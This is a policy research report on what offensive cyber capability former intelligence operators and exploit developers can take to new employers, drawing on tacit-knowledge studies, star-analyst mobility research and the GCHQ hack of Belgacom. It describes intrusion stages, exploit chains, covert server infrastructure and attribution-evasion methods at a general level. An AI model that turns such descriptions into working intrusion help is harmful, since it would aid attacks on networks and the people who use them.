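# Which Offensive Cyber Capabilities Leave With Former Intelligence Staff

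## What does an offensive cyber capability consist of?

An offensive cyber capability is the combination of people, software, equipment and organisation that lets someone break into computer systems repeatedly. Governments use it to spy, and some also use it to disrupt an adversary's machines. Max Smeets counted over 40 states that had publicly set up a military cyber command, and at least a dozen more that planned to, in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022). Private firms sell parts of the same capability. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021) reports that former members of Israeli intelligence founded the best known of these firms, NSO Group, which makes the phone spyware Pegasus, and that foreign firms regularly recruit former American government specialists.

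In this report, veterans are people who did offensive cyber work for an intelligence agency or a military and now do it for someone else. When an operator, the person who works inside a target network during an operation, resigns from her agency and joins a firm abroad, the firm may gain more or less than the agency loses. An agency with hundreds of operators may lose little from one departure, and a firm that has just hired its first operator may have nothing yet for her to work with. Working out what each has lost or gained requires a list of the capability's parts, which are easiest to see in use.

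### One operation from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a government is negotiating to buy gas from a neighbouring country and wants to know the lowest price the neighbour's energy ministry would accept. The figure is in documents that perhaps a dozen officials share.

A targeting officer works out which department holds the figure the government wants, which officials write to each other about it, and which machines they use. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's role definitions, targeting analysts keep an electronic folder on each target and submit proposed targets for vetting and a commander's approval. Someone also has to check that no sister unit or allied service is already in the ministry's network, because two teams in one network can expose each other. A linguist helps even at this stage, because an engineer would understand little of a foreign ministry's organisation chart,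 with its abbreviations and unofficial pecking order.

Before anyone accesses the ministry's network, a lawyer has to establish that the agency has the legal authority to do so. In Britain, the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 set out how senior ministers authorise "equipment interference", which covers hacking, as King's College London's *The ethics of offensive cyber* explains. American law puts military operations under Title 10 of the US Code and intelligence operations under Title 50, so the same intrusion can need different permission depending on who carries it out.

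The intrusion itself comes next, and Rob Joyce, who at the time led Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), divided it into six stages in a public talk. The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016) summarises the talk. The team studies the target, gets in, makes sure it can stay in, installs its tools, moves to other machines, and collects the data and takes it out. Joyce's sequence starts after the target has been chosen and approved, and it includes little about reading the collected data, but a good part of the staff works on these tasks.

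Analysts study the target. In the American scheme, one kind reconstructs the target's network from intercepted communications. Another, the exploitation analyst, looks for gaps in what the agency already collects and for ways into the network that would fill them. Both rely on signals access, the agency's standing ability to intercept communications through cables, telecom operators or partner services. Joyce told his audience that his teams often knew a network better than the people who had designed it. Chatham House describes the intelligence behind such operations as "often painstaking". In the invented case, the analysts learn that officials working from home connect to the ministry through a gateway, a device that admits outside connections. They also learn its make and version.

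A vulnerability analyst now searches the gateway's software for a flaw. A developer writes the code that exploits the flaw and the implant, the malware that will remain on the machine. A tester runs both against a copy of the gateway. (The Department of Defense combines analyst and developer into one role, the "capability developer"; Smeets lists them separately.) All three need access to the product, a laboratory and time. Meanwhile, a system administrator sets up the servers the operator will use to reach the ministry, and support staff register accounts and buy what the agency does not make itself.

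The operator enters the target only at this point. She has to decide whether an unfamiliar program on the gateway is a security product, whether a failed command has left a trace, and whether to carry on or pull out. These decisions are part of her tradecraft, the methods operators use to choose a way in, stay unnoticed and avoid being traced. The security specialist Dan Geer, whom Smeets quotes, thinks it is harder to predict what conditions a tool will face inside a target than to find the flaw that lets it in. Part of the operator's skill is tacit knowledge, which she could not fully write down.

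The copied documents go to the linguist, and then to analysts who know the country and can judge whether the figure is the ministry's real floor or a number that one department suggested to another. A reporter writes up their findings. If the report arrives after the negotiators have signed, the whole effort has achieved nothing. Smeets makes the same point about disruptive operations, noting that US Cyber Command might wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iranian policy.

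The U.S. Department of Defense's *Cyber Workforce Framework* lists 74 work roles in seven groups, many of them defensive or managerial. The people in the gas operation come from at least four of these groups. The operator, the developer and the targeting and exploitation analysts belong to "cyberspace effects", the linguist to intelligence, the administrator to IT and the lawyer to "enablers". According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the U.S. military's Cyber Mission Force had over 6,200 people when its teams reached full operational capacity in May 2018, and separate support teams do analysis and planning for the teams on mission. A small service would give several of these jobs to one person, but someone would still have to do each of them.

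### Exploits

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software or hardware to do something its owner did not permit. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty people from the trade and from government, shows that most of the work is in turning a flaw into a usable exploit. A researcher reads through the product's code, which may run to millions of lines, looking for small mistakes. When she finds one, she has to work out whether it allows anything useful, whether it works every time, whether it might alert the target, and which versions of the product it affects. The amount of testing that follows depends on how cautious the customer is. Longer testing gives the manufacturer more time to find and fix the same flaw. In early 2025, interviewees estimated that the whole process takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used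 product.

One exploit is often not enough to achieve the whole effect on a modern system, so developers combine several, called primitives, into an exploit chain. In the gas operation, one primitive might let the operator run a program on the gateway and another might give her administrator rights there. Not every primitive fits every chain. A company that lacks a primitive it needs may buy one from a broker, often without learning who found it or who else has it. The chain no longer works as built once the manufacturer fixes the flaw that any one primitive exploits.

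A zero-day is a flaw that the product's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. An N-day is a flaw that the maker does know about, whether or not a fix exists or the owner has installed it. Usage varies a little. DeSombre Bernsen uses "N-day" only for publicly disclosed flaws, usually with a fix available, while Smeets divides N-days into patched and unpatched. Even patched N-days stay useful, because owners are slow to install fixes. Smeets reports that makers of industrial control systems took 150 days on average to produce a fix, and their customers then took more time to install it. His example is the malware that Sandworm, a Russian state group, used against Ukraine's power grid in December 2016, which included an exploit for a known flaw in Siemens protective relays.

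Joyce called zero-days overrated and said that the NSA held very few. He had some reason to play them down, since he was the public face of an agency that critics accused of hoarding them. But others with less at stake have come to a similar view. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the US government was keeping back "probably dozens" a year, not hundreds or thousands. *From Chaos to Capability*, by DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, reports that government and industry experts at a Dartmouth roundtable in October 2025 agreed that a large portion of real operations need no new zero-day, because people reuse passwords and misconfigure their systems. Joyce, however, was speaking of large corporate networks. For the hardest targets, DeSombre Bernsen argues, an agency probably does need zero-days or other custom-made tools, so the exploits an employer needs depend on whom it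 wants to spy on.

### Infrastructure

Smeets distinguishes control infrastructure, which an operation uses up, from infrastructure that outlasts the operation. Control infrastructure includes the web domains and email accounts used to first approach the target, and the command-and-control servers through which operators send instructions to their implants and receive data back. If the ministry's defenders discover the gas operation, the agency will generally abandon all of this. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Some organisations run whole operations just to take over legitimate web servers, from which they launch later operations.

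Preparatory infrastructure keeps an organisation ready to operate and normally survives a failed operation. It includes maps of foreign networks, databases of possible targets, and the cyber range, a simulated network on which staff train and test their tools. Smeets reports that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, keeps a database of computers used by engineers and administrators in network operation centres around the world, because whoever controls an administrator's machine can reach many other systems. An operation can also add to this infrastructure. When GCHQ broke into the Belgian telecom company Belgacom in 2010 and 2011, it reached routers from which it could intercept the traffic of roaming smartphones, which gave it access to targets unconnected to Belgacom's own business.

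Britain's National Cyber Force, a joint military and intelligence hacking organisation, also prefers reusable capabilities. Its paper *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes building "blocks of capability" that staff can adapt to many tasks with little tailoring, because there is no time to start from nothing in a crisis.

### Two lists of components

In *No Shortcuts*, Smeets divides an offensive cyber capability into five elements: people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. He considers people the most important. The toolset is the software that operators use other than exploits, especially implants. Organisational structure covers how units share resources and knowledge. According to American University's *Book Review*, he argues that a structure that blurs the line between military work and espionage raises the risk of exposure.

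DeSombre and colleagues, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, use five "pillars" instead:

- Vulnerability research and exploitation: finding flaws and writing exploits for them.
- Malware payload development: writing what runs on the target once the exploit has worked.
- Technical command and control: servers, domain names, hosting and the accounts that deliver the attack.
- Operational management: choosing targets and organising teams and resources.
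- Training and support: teaching others to run operations.

The two lists overlap on most of the technical elements. Smeets's exploits and toolset correspond to the first two pillars, his control infrastructure to technical command and control, and his organisational structure, roughly, to operational management. Smeets gives people their own heading, while the pillars spread them across all five activities. The lists differ because they serve different purposes. Smeets asks what a state must build, so he includes target databases and cyber ranges, which do not clearly fit any of the pillars. The Atlantic Council group asks how capability spreads from one holder to another, so it gives the training of new people a separate pillar, while Smeets has no heading for it.

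The pillars also help show which parts of a capability a supplier provides and which parts export controls cover. Public evidence suggests that NSO Group is active in every pillar but does least in operational management, since its clients choose the targets. In 2021 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states on goods with both civilian and military uses, covered only technical command and control. An earlier version had also covered parts of the exploit and malware pillars. Neither version covered operational management or training.

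Neither list has a heading for signals access or legal authority. Smeets counts lawyers among the people, but a lawyer can only advise on a power that the state holds. The National Cyber Force, by contrast, says it pools "expertise, resources, and authorities", and that it draws on GCHQ's global intelligence and the foreign intelligence service's skill in running human agents. A company with everything on both lists could still need a warrant to operate lawfully. A chapter in *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026) considers warrants that would let companies do otherwise unlawful things on the British state's behalf.

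### Where each component resides

To work out what an operator who resigns can take, it is useful to sort the parts of a capability by where they are kept. Some are kept in more than one place. An exploit is a file, but repairing it after the manufacturer changes the product depends on a developer's knowledge. A target database is also a file, but it goes out of date unless signals access keeps supplying new data. The table lists each part under the place where most of it is kept.

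| Where it resides | What resides there | Smeets's heading | Atlantic Council pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's head | Skill in finding flaws and writing exploits; tradecraft; languages; familiarity with particular targets | People | Part of all five |
| A file | Exploits and exploit chains; implants; command-and-control software; network maps and target databases; manuals | Exploits; toolset; part of infrastructure | Vulnerability research; malware payloads; part of command and control |
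| Equipment and contracts | Servers, domains and accounts; test laboratories and cyber ranges; agreements with exploit suppliers; the physical side of signals access | Infrastructure | Technical command and control |
| A team's routines | Handovers between analysts, developers and operators; testing before use; review of plans; checks against other units' operations; training of recruits | Organisational structure | Operational management; training and support |
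| A state's legal powers | Warrants and ministerial authorisations; authority to intercept communications | No heading | No pillar |

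## What do operators and exploit developers take with them when they leave?

Operators and exploit developers who resign and obey the law leave their agency's files, servers and warrants behind and take only what is in their heads. Some of that is information they could quickly write down, such as who runs which unit or how a target's network fits together. Most of the rest is skill, which they could only partly put in writing for a new employer.

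### Skill that its holder cannot write down

Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on "tacit knowledge". "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi define explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and then store, copy and send. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so people cannot pass it on through documents alone. Their example is riding a bicycle, which parents teach by showing the child what to do and then letting the child try and fall.

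Physicists depend on it too. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and much was soon written about it, but Collins met nobody who had made one work from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting and telephoning one that already had a working laser, or because somebody moved from one to another. Only four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved a long-term move, so repeated short contact was often enough.

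Collins described one of the missing details much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could do so without knowing why it mattered.

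Even the experts did not always know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Experienced people bring both useful and pointless habits, and often cannot tell them apart. The same will be true of veterans who rebuild their old agency's procedures somewhere else.

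Trust matters as well. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement on sapphire crystals that Western physicists failed to repeat for about twenty years. They succeeded after a group from Glasgow visited Moscow and a member of the Moscow team visited Glasgow. If an employer's own staff suspect that the foreign veterans still report to their old service, the two groups may teach each other little, even when they work in the same room.

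A government's hacking programme needs hundreds of people, so nuclear weapons are a better comparison than lasers, which a few people can build. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By one estimate, a new designer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful, and by another, full training could take ten. Younger designers learned by working next to older ones. One man tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

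The early history of the atomic bomb helps distinguish the knowledge that moves with documents from the knowledge that moves with people. The Soviet Union had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but nobody on its team had worked on the original. The documents let Soviet scientists drop some lines of research, but they still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain had experienced people as well as documents. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and some of them helped compile a working manual from memory. Britain still needed five years. Its Los Alamos veterans could list the bomb's components clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. They had not done every job at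 the laboratory between them, and the British project had to work out the rest again. By 1952 it had more than 1,000 people working on the weapon alone.

These durations are weak evidence of how much of the delay came from missing skill. Both countries also had to produce plutonium, and the British project had to compete with other parts of the state for staff. The designers also had a motive for stressing their own judgement, since most people in the laboratories opposed a ban on nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi note, however, that the minority who favoured a ban did not dispute the importance of judgement. A simple design may also need less skill than an advanced one. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

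Hacking is easier to learn alone than bomb design in one important respect. A developer can run an exploit against a copy of the product a thousand times and see at once whether it works, while weapons designers had few tests and could not put instruments inside the bomb. Such practice helps least with what a laboratory can't reproduce, such as how an alert defender will react to something odd. So tacit knowledge probably matters most for work inside well-defended live networks and least for writing ordinary malware. An aspiring cyber unit can also find this knowledge outside intelligence agencies by recruiting from companies that legally test other firms' defences, just as a bomb programme can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power.

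### Judgement and discipline

An operator inside a live network can't rely on procedure alone, because defenders keep changing what she encounters. Smeets (2017), in *When Routine Isn't Enough*, builds on a remark by Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation that cyber operations have no "forced entry". An intruder gets in because the system allows something its designers thought they had prevented. A technique that worked last month may fail today, so Smeets argues that military commands have to let operators depart from routine. An experienced operator has seen many networks and failed commands, so she notices sooner when something is wrong. Her new employer can give her the hardest targets or have her work beside a junior operator to catch mistakes.

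*Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, comes closest to putting a price on this skill. US Cyber Command calls the job "interactive on-net operator" and counts it among its three critical roles, alongside capability developer and exploitation analyst. Training and certification take one to nearly three years, and Army, Air Force and Marine Corps officials estimated the cost at $220,000 to $500,000 per person.

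The estimates cover a series of advanced courses. They exclude travel and the trainee's earlier training for her military career field. GAO could not check the amounts because the cost varies with the training contract and the number of students. Calendar time is also a rough measure of learning. Army officials described long breaks between courses, and certification has requirements beyond the courses.

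More importantly for a prospective employer, the figures cover only roughly what the American services spend to get someone certified to work in a live network. They do not measure how good that person is or how much she learns in her first five years on the job. Nor do they show what a foreign service would save by hiring her, since it might want only part of the course or might have to build the whole school first. Army officials told GAO that officers had at times completed a year-long course and left the military soon after certifying, which means they took little with them beyond the course. The Navy and the Air Force required three further years of service, about one assignment, so their operators normally left with at least some practice. For an employer, the number of years a candidate worked after certifying is probably more informative than the certificate.

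Operational discipline is the habit of leaving few traces, keeping operations separate and stopping when the risk is too high. People learn it from rules, from supervisors who refuse permission and from operations that went wrong. Agencies insist on it partly because, as Smeets points out, how one operation is run can affect whether others succeed. For example, an operator who uses a zero-day may make work harder for every colleague who was counting on the same flaw.

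A firm that hires such an operator gets someone who takes these precautions unprompted and can write the rules for everyone else. But discipline is less portable than a list of her skills suggests, because it depends partly on managers backing the rules even when that delays results. If the director overrules her to meet a client's deadline, the firm loses the benefit of her discipline.

### Finding flaws and choosing targets

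An exploit developer's skill shows mainly in what she decides not to pursue. She has a sense of where programmers tend to make mistakes, which odd behaviour deserves another week and which flaws will never become reliable exploits. She learns this from the exploits she has finished and the ones she has abandoned, much as the weapons designers MacKenzie interviewed learned which parts of a computer model to trust by comparing predictions with test results over many years.

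A developer who leaves an agency mostly helps her new employer produce exploits faster. Leaving theft aside, the exploits she already wrote stay with the agency, but she can start writing exploits for another product at once. Her experience saves a lot of time. In Collins's account, anybody who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days, while laboratories without that experience failed repeatedly. A developer who moves to an unfamiliar kind of product loses some of this advantage, since she has to learn how its makers write and protect their code.

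Outsiders easily underrate the skill of choosing whom to attack and through which machine. Smeets quotes the talk in which Joyce called zero-days overrated. In large networks, Joyce said, "persistence and focus will get you in" by other routes that are easier, less risky and often more productive. If he is right, an employer can gain a good deal from a veteran who brings no exploits but knows how to study an organisation, work out which employee's machine leads to the information, and keep looking after the obvious routes have failed.

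Joyce offered no figures, and he was advising defenders to fix ordinary weaknesses before worrying about exotic ones. His claim also fits a big agency better than a small firm, because persistence requires someone to be paid to watch a target for months until an opening appears. Matthew Monte, who had worked in the US intelligence community, makes a related point, quoted by Smeets, that attackers first build an infrastructure and then work through a great many failures. A single veteran can bring the patience, but her employer has to provide the salaries and servers.

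Her sense of targets may also depend on the country she knows. In a review of Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Taber explains Collins's later view that a significant part of tacit knowledge resides in a society and that individuals draw on it from there. Someone who has spent ten years targeting Russian ministries knows which messages a Russian official would find strange. She would be much less sure with officials in the Gulf and would need a local colleague to tell her what they would find strange.

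### Organising, teaching and knowing people

Senior veterans also know how a good unit is organised, including its need for testers and linguists, who approves what, and when a lawyer has to see the plan. Smeets recounts that legal experts helped specify the notification plan, mission checklist and authorisation process for Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's 2016 campaign against the Islamic State's use of the internet. A planner on such an operation could reproduce much of the checklist from memory. Junior operators see less of this because they mostly know their own part.

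An employer starting from nothing gains the most from a veteran's knowledge of how a service is organized, since it is the most likely to hire hackers and forget the analysts. But the layout the veteran remembers suited a force of thousands, and a service of eighty people that copies all of its committees may spend its effort on precision it does not need. Veterans can also say which approaches are worth trying. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat knowledge of how hard a task is as something that spreads separately from the skill to do it. Britain's 1952 nuclear test, for example, weakened the French belief that only a superpower could build a bomb. Similarly, a government may fund a project it would otherwise have dropped if a former operator says that a certain kind of target is within reach.

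Teaching can multiply the value of everything else a veteran brings, because if she trains ten people, they keep some of her skills after she leaves. It is also the slowest way to use her expertise. Pupils pick up tacit knowledge by working next to her, preferably on real operations, and they need enough background to fill the gaps in her explanations. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly argue that written instructions work only for readers from a similar technical culture. A service will get much less from her if its recruits have never administered a network.

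People who are good at the work are not necessarily good at explaining it, and a contractor may have a reason to explain it badly, because her employer can do without her once her trainees can do the job. The laser physicists were in a similar position with their rivals. They rarely refused a visit, but some answered questions without volunteering anything, and one told Collins that he had always given "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An employer who wants a contractor to train others should pay her for each person who learns the job, or at least keep employing her on good terms after they have learned it.

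Former staff take with them the professional contacts they made through years of shared work and at the conferences of a small trade. A former developer knows who sells reliable exploits, who exaggerates and which of her old colleagues are unhappy. Her new employer uses her to recruit more people and to reach suppliers who would ignore a stranger. Colleagues still at the agency cannot lawfully tell her about their current work, so her most useful contacts are usually people who have also left.

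Finally, a veteran knows how her former agency works. She may know which countries and companies it watches, how it recognises other intruders, what its tools look like and how long it takes to approve an operation. She learned most of this just by working there. A new employer could use it to hide from the agency or to find the agency's operators in the employer's own networks. Secrecy obligations cover this knowledge more clearly than the rest of what she takes with her, and it can damage the agency even if she never does technical work again.

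### What lasts and what goes out of date

Each of these things combines habits with facts. The habits stay useful across employers and products, while the facts are about a particular tool, target or office and go out of date when it changes. None of the studies of tacit knowledge measured how quickly skills like these decay, so the table lists what makes them outdated but doesn't give dates.

| What the veteran brings | What lasts | What expires, and why |
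|---|---|---|
| Judgement in a live network | Noticing that something is wrong; knowing when to stop | Familiarity with particular security products, as their makers update them |
| Operational discipline | Keeping operations apart; leaving few traces | Particular ways of hiding, once defenders learn to spot them |
| Exploit development | A sense of where flaws occur and which are worth pursuing | Details of one product's code and protections, with each major release |
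| Target selection | Asking who holds the information and whose machine leads to it | Names and network layouts, as staff move and the target replaces equipment |
| Organisation | Knowing which jobs a unit needs and how they connect | The agency's own forms and approval steps, which may not suit the new employer at all |
| Teaching | Explaining, correcting and setting exercises | Course material, as products and defences change |
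| Contacts | A reputation in the trade | Knowledge of who works where and sells what |
| The former agency | Its general habits and priorities | Its current targets, tools and staff, as soon as it changes them |

An agency can make some of this knowledge go out of date sooner. When someone leaves for a worrying employer, it can retire the tools they knew and move operations to new servers, although this costs money and spoils work in progress. It can do much less about that person's habits or its own, since a large organisation does not change how it chooses targets just because one person has resigned.

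Even the lasting habits need practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi observe that skills decay without it, and a veteran who has spent five years selling contracts may remember what good work looks like but no longer be able to do it. She could still be a sound manager or reviewer. An employer hiring for hands-on work should ask what a candidate did last year before asking which agency she came from.

### Does the skill survive a change of employer?

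Someone who did excellent work at a large agency may do ordinary work elsewhere. Research on stock analysts is the best evidence here on how much a move can hurt performance. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts whom the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked among the best in their industry, based on votes by the money managers who used their research. The researchers chose analysts because most who change banks stay in the New York area, follow the same industry and serve the same clients, so a change in performance probably has something to do with the employer.

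Of the analysts who moved, 46% did poorly in the year afterwards. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. About a quarter of the movers left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one, and their performance fell the most. More than half moved between similar banks, and they did worse for two years before catching up with analysts who had stayed. Those who moved to a bigger bank often did no worse than before. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told Groysberg and colleagues that he had spent three days getting information from a company that his assistant at Merrill would have got in less than an hour.

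Star analysts who brought research analysts, salespeople and traders with them did better than those who moved alone. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) that analysts who moved with other members of their team showed no significant decline in performance in either the short or the long term. Groysberg and Lee found in *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (2009) that stars hired to start a new activity declined in both the short and the long term, while those hired to reinforce an existing one declined only in the short term. Moving with colleagues preserved some of the performance of those hired to start something new.

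Other factors may explain part of the fall. Banks tend to hire analysts near their peak, and some would have slipped anyway, although the comparison with analysts who stayed reduces this concern. Clients' votes may reflect a bank's sales force as well as an analyst's insight. The stars who could persuade a team to follow them may have been better, or better liked, than those who could not. Groysberg and colleagues warn against generalising too far from one profession.

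The finding about analysts is a better guide to whether operators do worse after a move than to how much worse they do. An operator at a large agency depends on other people's work at least as much as an analyst at Merrill does, and operators usually move from a leading agency to a smaller service or a private firm, the kind of move that hurt analysts most. Operators may lose even more than analysts did, because an analyst who changed banks could still telephone the same companies, while an operator who changes countries no longer has the intercepts that told her where to look. Veterans hired to found a government's first cyber unit also have to start a new activity, and analysts who moved to do that did badly even in the long run.

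However, the analysts' new banks competed with other banks that had their own stars. A mid-tier state may compare a veteran with its existing staff, or have nobody to compare her with. Even if she is a fifth less effective than she was at her agency, she may still be the best operator the country has ever employed. That is a good reason to hire her, but it does not show that the country can now do what her agency does. The 20% figure describes positions in a magazine's poll and is not a sound estimate for hacking.

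Developers probably lose less than operators when they leave. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* suggests that skilled craftspeople such as chefs and hair stylists can take their expertise from one workplace to another. A developer who searches a commercial product for flaws is in a somewhat similar position. She needs the product, a laboratory and time, but an employer with money can supply most of that, and the same product is on sale everywhere. An operator's work depends more on things that can't be bought. These comparisons don't replace a study of developers and operators themselves, which their employers have little reason to allow.

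The analyst studies suggest hiring several people who have worked together, as the United Arab Emirates did with a group of American operators. They also suggest planning for departures, since 36% of the star analysts the banks hired had left within three years and another 29% left within the next two. The slowest American trainees need about three years to certify as operators, so a veteran who stays that long might see one class through certification but not a second.

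## What stays with the agency?

Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress that the military struggles to keep its most experienced operators because private employers make them lucrative offers (*Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, 2026). But an employer who hires one of these operators does not gain the intercepted traffic, target databases, implants, agents or legal powers the operator used to work with.

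The British operation against Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecom company, is the best public case for judging how much what stays with the agency matters, because the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked GCHQ's documents about it.

### The operation against Belgacom

The Intercept (2015) worked with a Dutch and a Belgian newspaper to reconstruct the operation from the leaked documents and interviews with people familiar with the later investigation. GCHQ staff wrote some of these documents to report their own success, and the British government has never acknowledged the operation. But code names from the documents also appear in the malware that investigators found at Belgacom, so there is little doubt that GCHQ was responsible.

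Preparation began in 2009, when GCHQ and its Five Eyes partners, the agencies of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, started developing ways to break into telecom networks. Encryption was making intercepted messages harder to read, so GCHQ wanted to collect them inside the networks before they were encrypted. Belgacom was an attractive target because a subsidiary ran one of the world's largest roaming hubs, which connect travellers' phones to foreign networks. Anyone in the field could have worked that out. But the same people working outside GCHQ would not have had allied agencies to develop the methods with. They would also have had less use for the hub, because GCHQ was already following people whose phones would connect through it.

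GCHQ then had to find out which computers Belgacom's engineers used. Using a tool that Canadian colleagues helped to improve in early 2011, its staff searched intercepted traffic for the engineers' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. They compared the addresses with a store of billions of intercepted cookies, small files that websites place on a visitor's computer, and confirmed the identities of three engineers. A private team could have found the names of Belgacom engineers on LinkedIn. But to match names to computers as GCHQ did, it would have needed a store of past traffic, which it could not have collected after choosing its target.

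GCHQ planned to infect the three men's computers using Quantum Insert, which redirects a chosen person's browser to a malicious page, in this case an imitation of LinkedIn. This requires access that lets operators watch and interfere with the person's web traffic, and they lose that access when they resign. However, Security Affairs' *The Belgacom hack was the work of the UK GCHQ intelligence agency*, which reports on the Belgian investigation, describes the method as spear-phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages tailored to the recipient. Any competent team can do that, although an engineer may notice the message and report it. If Security Affairs is right, GCHQ's signals access helped more with identifying the three men than with getting into their computers.

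By the end of March 2011, GCHQ controlled the engineers' computers and was using their access rights to move through the company's networks. A second push reached the data links between Belgacom and other mobile operators by December. The malware, which security researchers named Regin, infected more than 120 of the company's computer systems, and investigators found that the attackers had also compromised the routers at the core of its international network. Former GCHQ operators working alone would have been least disadvantaged at this stage, because so much of it depended on their own skill, but they would first have had to write a replacement for Regin. The Intercept could not establish how GCHQ got into the routers. If someone tampered with them before delivery, as the NSA is known to do with such equipment, a private team would also have lacked that physical access.

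Finally, GCHQ needed people who could make use of the traffic. Belgacom's subsidiary also carried calls and emails to and from the Middle East, North Africa and South America. Analysts had to know whose phones to look for, and linguists had to understand what those people said. The hackers alone would have had far more material than they could read. Little is public about what GCHQ learned from the traffic, so the value of this last stage is hard to judge.

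### Cover, legal authority and protection from prosecution

The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) reports that Belgian police traced the stolen data to servers the attackers had rented in India, Indonesia, the Netherlands, Romania and elsewhere. The hosting companies gave the police their customers' names and addresses in Germany and Denmark, but nobody with those names had lived there, and one address was a theatre. Some of the payments came from prepaid cards obtained anonymously in Kent and other places. GCHQ's internal rules required all its hacking to be "U.K. deniable".

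A private team can imitate much of this infrastructure, since anyone careful can rent a server under a false name. The agency's advantage is that it has servers and identities ready before an operation starts and can replace any that defenders discover. Former staff remember how to set these up, but they can hardly reuse their old servers, because their former colleagues control them and would notice.

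After GCHQ's cover failed, the state still protected its staff. In Britain, a senior GCHQ official had to approve any hack of a foreign organisation, and the most sensitive operations sometimes needed the foreign secretary's approval. This approval did not make the hacking legal in Belgium, which opened a criminal investigation. But the investigators did not expect to arrest anyone in Britain or have them extradited, and one person close to the case said that "we knew it was never going to go to court". Europol, the European Union's police agency, refused to help them investigate a member state. Prosecutors also feared a diplomatic dispute, and Belgium needed American help against terrorism.

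If the same people had done this for a private client, no minister would have approved it, and the British police would have had good reason to help the Belgians find them.

In the United States, too, the authority belongs to a chain of command, not to the operator. Secrecy News' *Congress Authorizes Military Action in Cyberspace* (2011) quotes the provision under which the Department of Defense may conduct offensive operations in cyberspace "upon direction by the President". The Trump administration delegated additional authority over some military cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). An operator who resigns leaves this chain of command, and ordinary laws against computer crime apply to her again. A foreign government can authorise her work under its own law but cannot change the law of her home country, so she may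 still risk arrest when she returns.

Legal authority and the approval process both stay with the agency, and some veterans will be glad to escape the approvals. Chatham House found that many democracies require high-level authorisation for offensive operations. A private employer can decide in an afternoon. A team that leaves can therefore act faster, but without legal authority its members face much greater personal risk.

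### Exploits, test ranges and agents

A developer who leaves may remember a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't fixed, but the agency keeps the researchers, testers and purchasing budget that supply new ones. Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, estimated that the American government kept dozens of zero-days a year before 2014. This often-quoted figure covers a period when the NSA largely decided for itself which flaws to keep. In January 2014 President Obama made telling the manufacturer the default, and the White House took over the decision. Healey estimated that the government had since kept fewer than ten a year, and that its whole stock was probably in the dozens and unlikely to be much above 50 or 60.

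He was more confident about the later period, partly because of press reports that in one year the government had kept only about two of the roughly 100 flaws it reviewed. For the earlier period he relied on the NSA's statement that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws it reviewed, and on a leaked budget of $25.1 million to buy more. Both estimates are now ten years old. They also leave out products that Americans and their allies hardly use, such as a Chinese firewall for which the NSA had exploits, so the stock for use against foreign targets may have been larger.

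Healey assumed that an unused zero-day has a half-life of about twelve months. At that rate, a veteran who remembered 40 of them would have about 20 left after one year and 10 after two, and few veterans are likely to know nearly that many. Some flaws last longer. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits that almost certainly came from the NSA. The exploits dated from 2013, yet several used flaws that still appeared to be unknown to the public. The leak also shows that an agency's files can get out without anyone resigning, but whoever gets them that way does not get the staff who keep them working.

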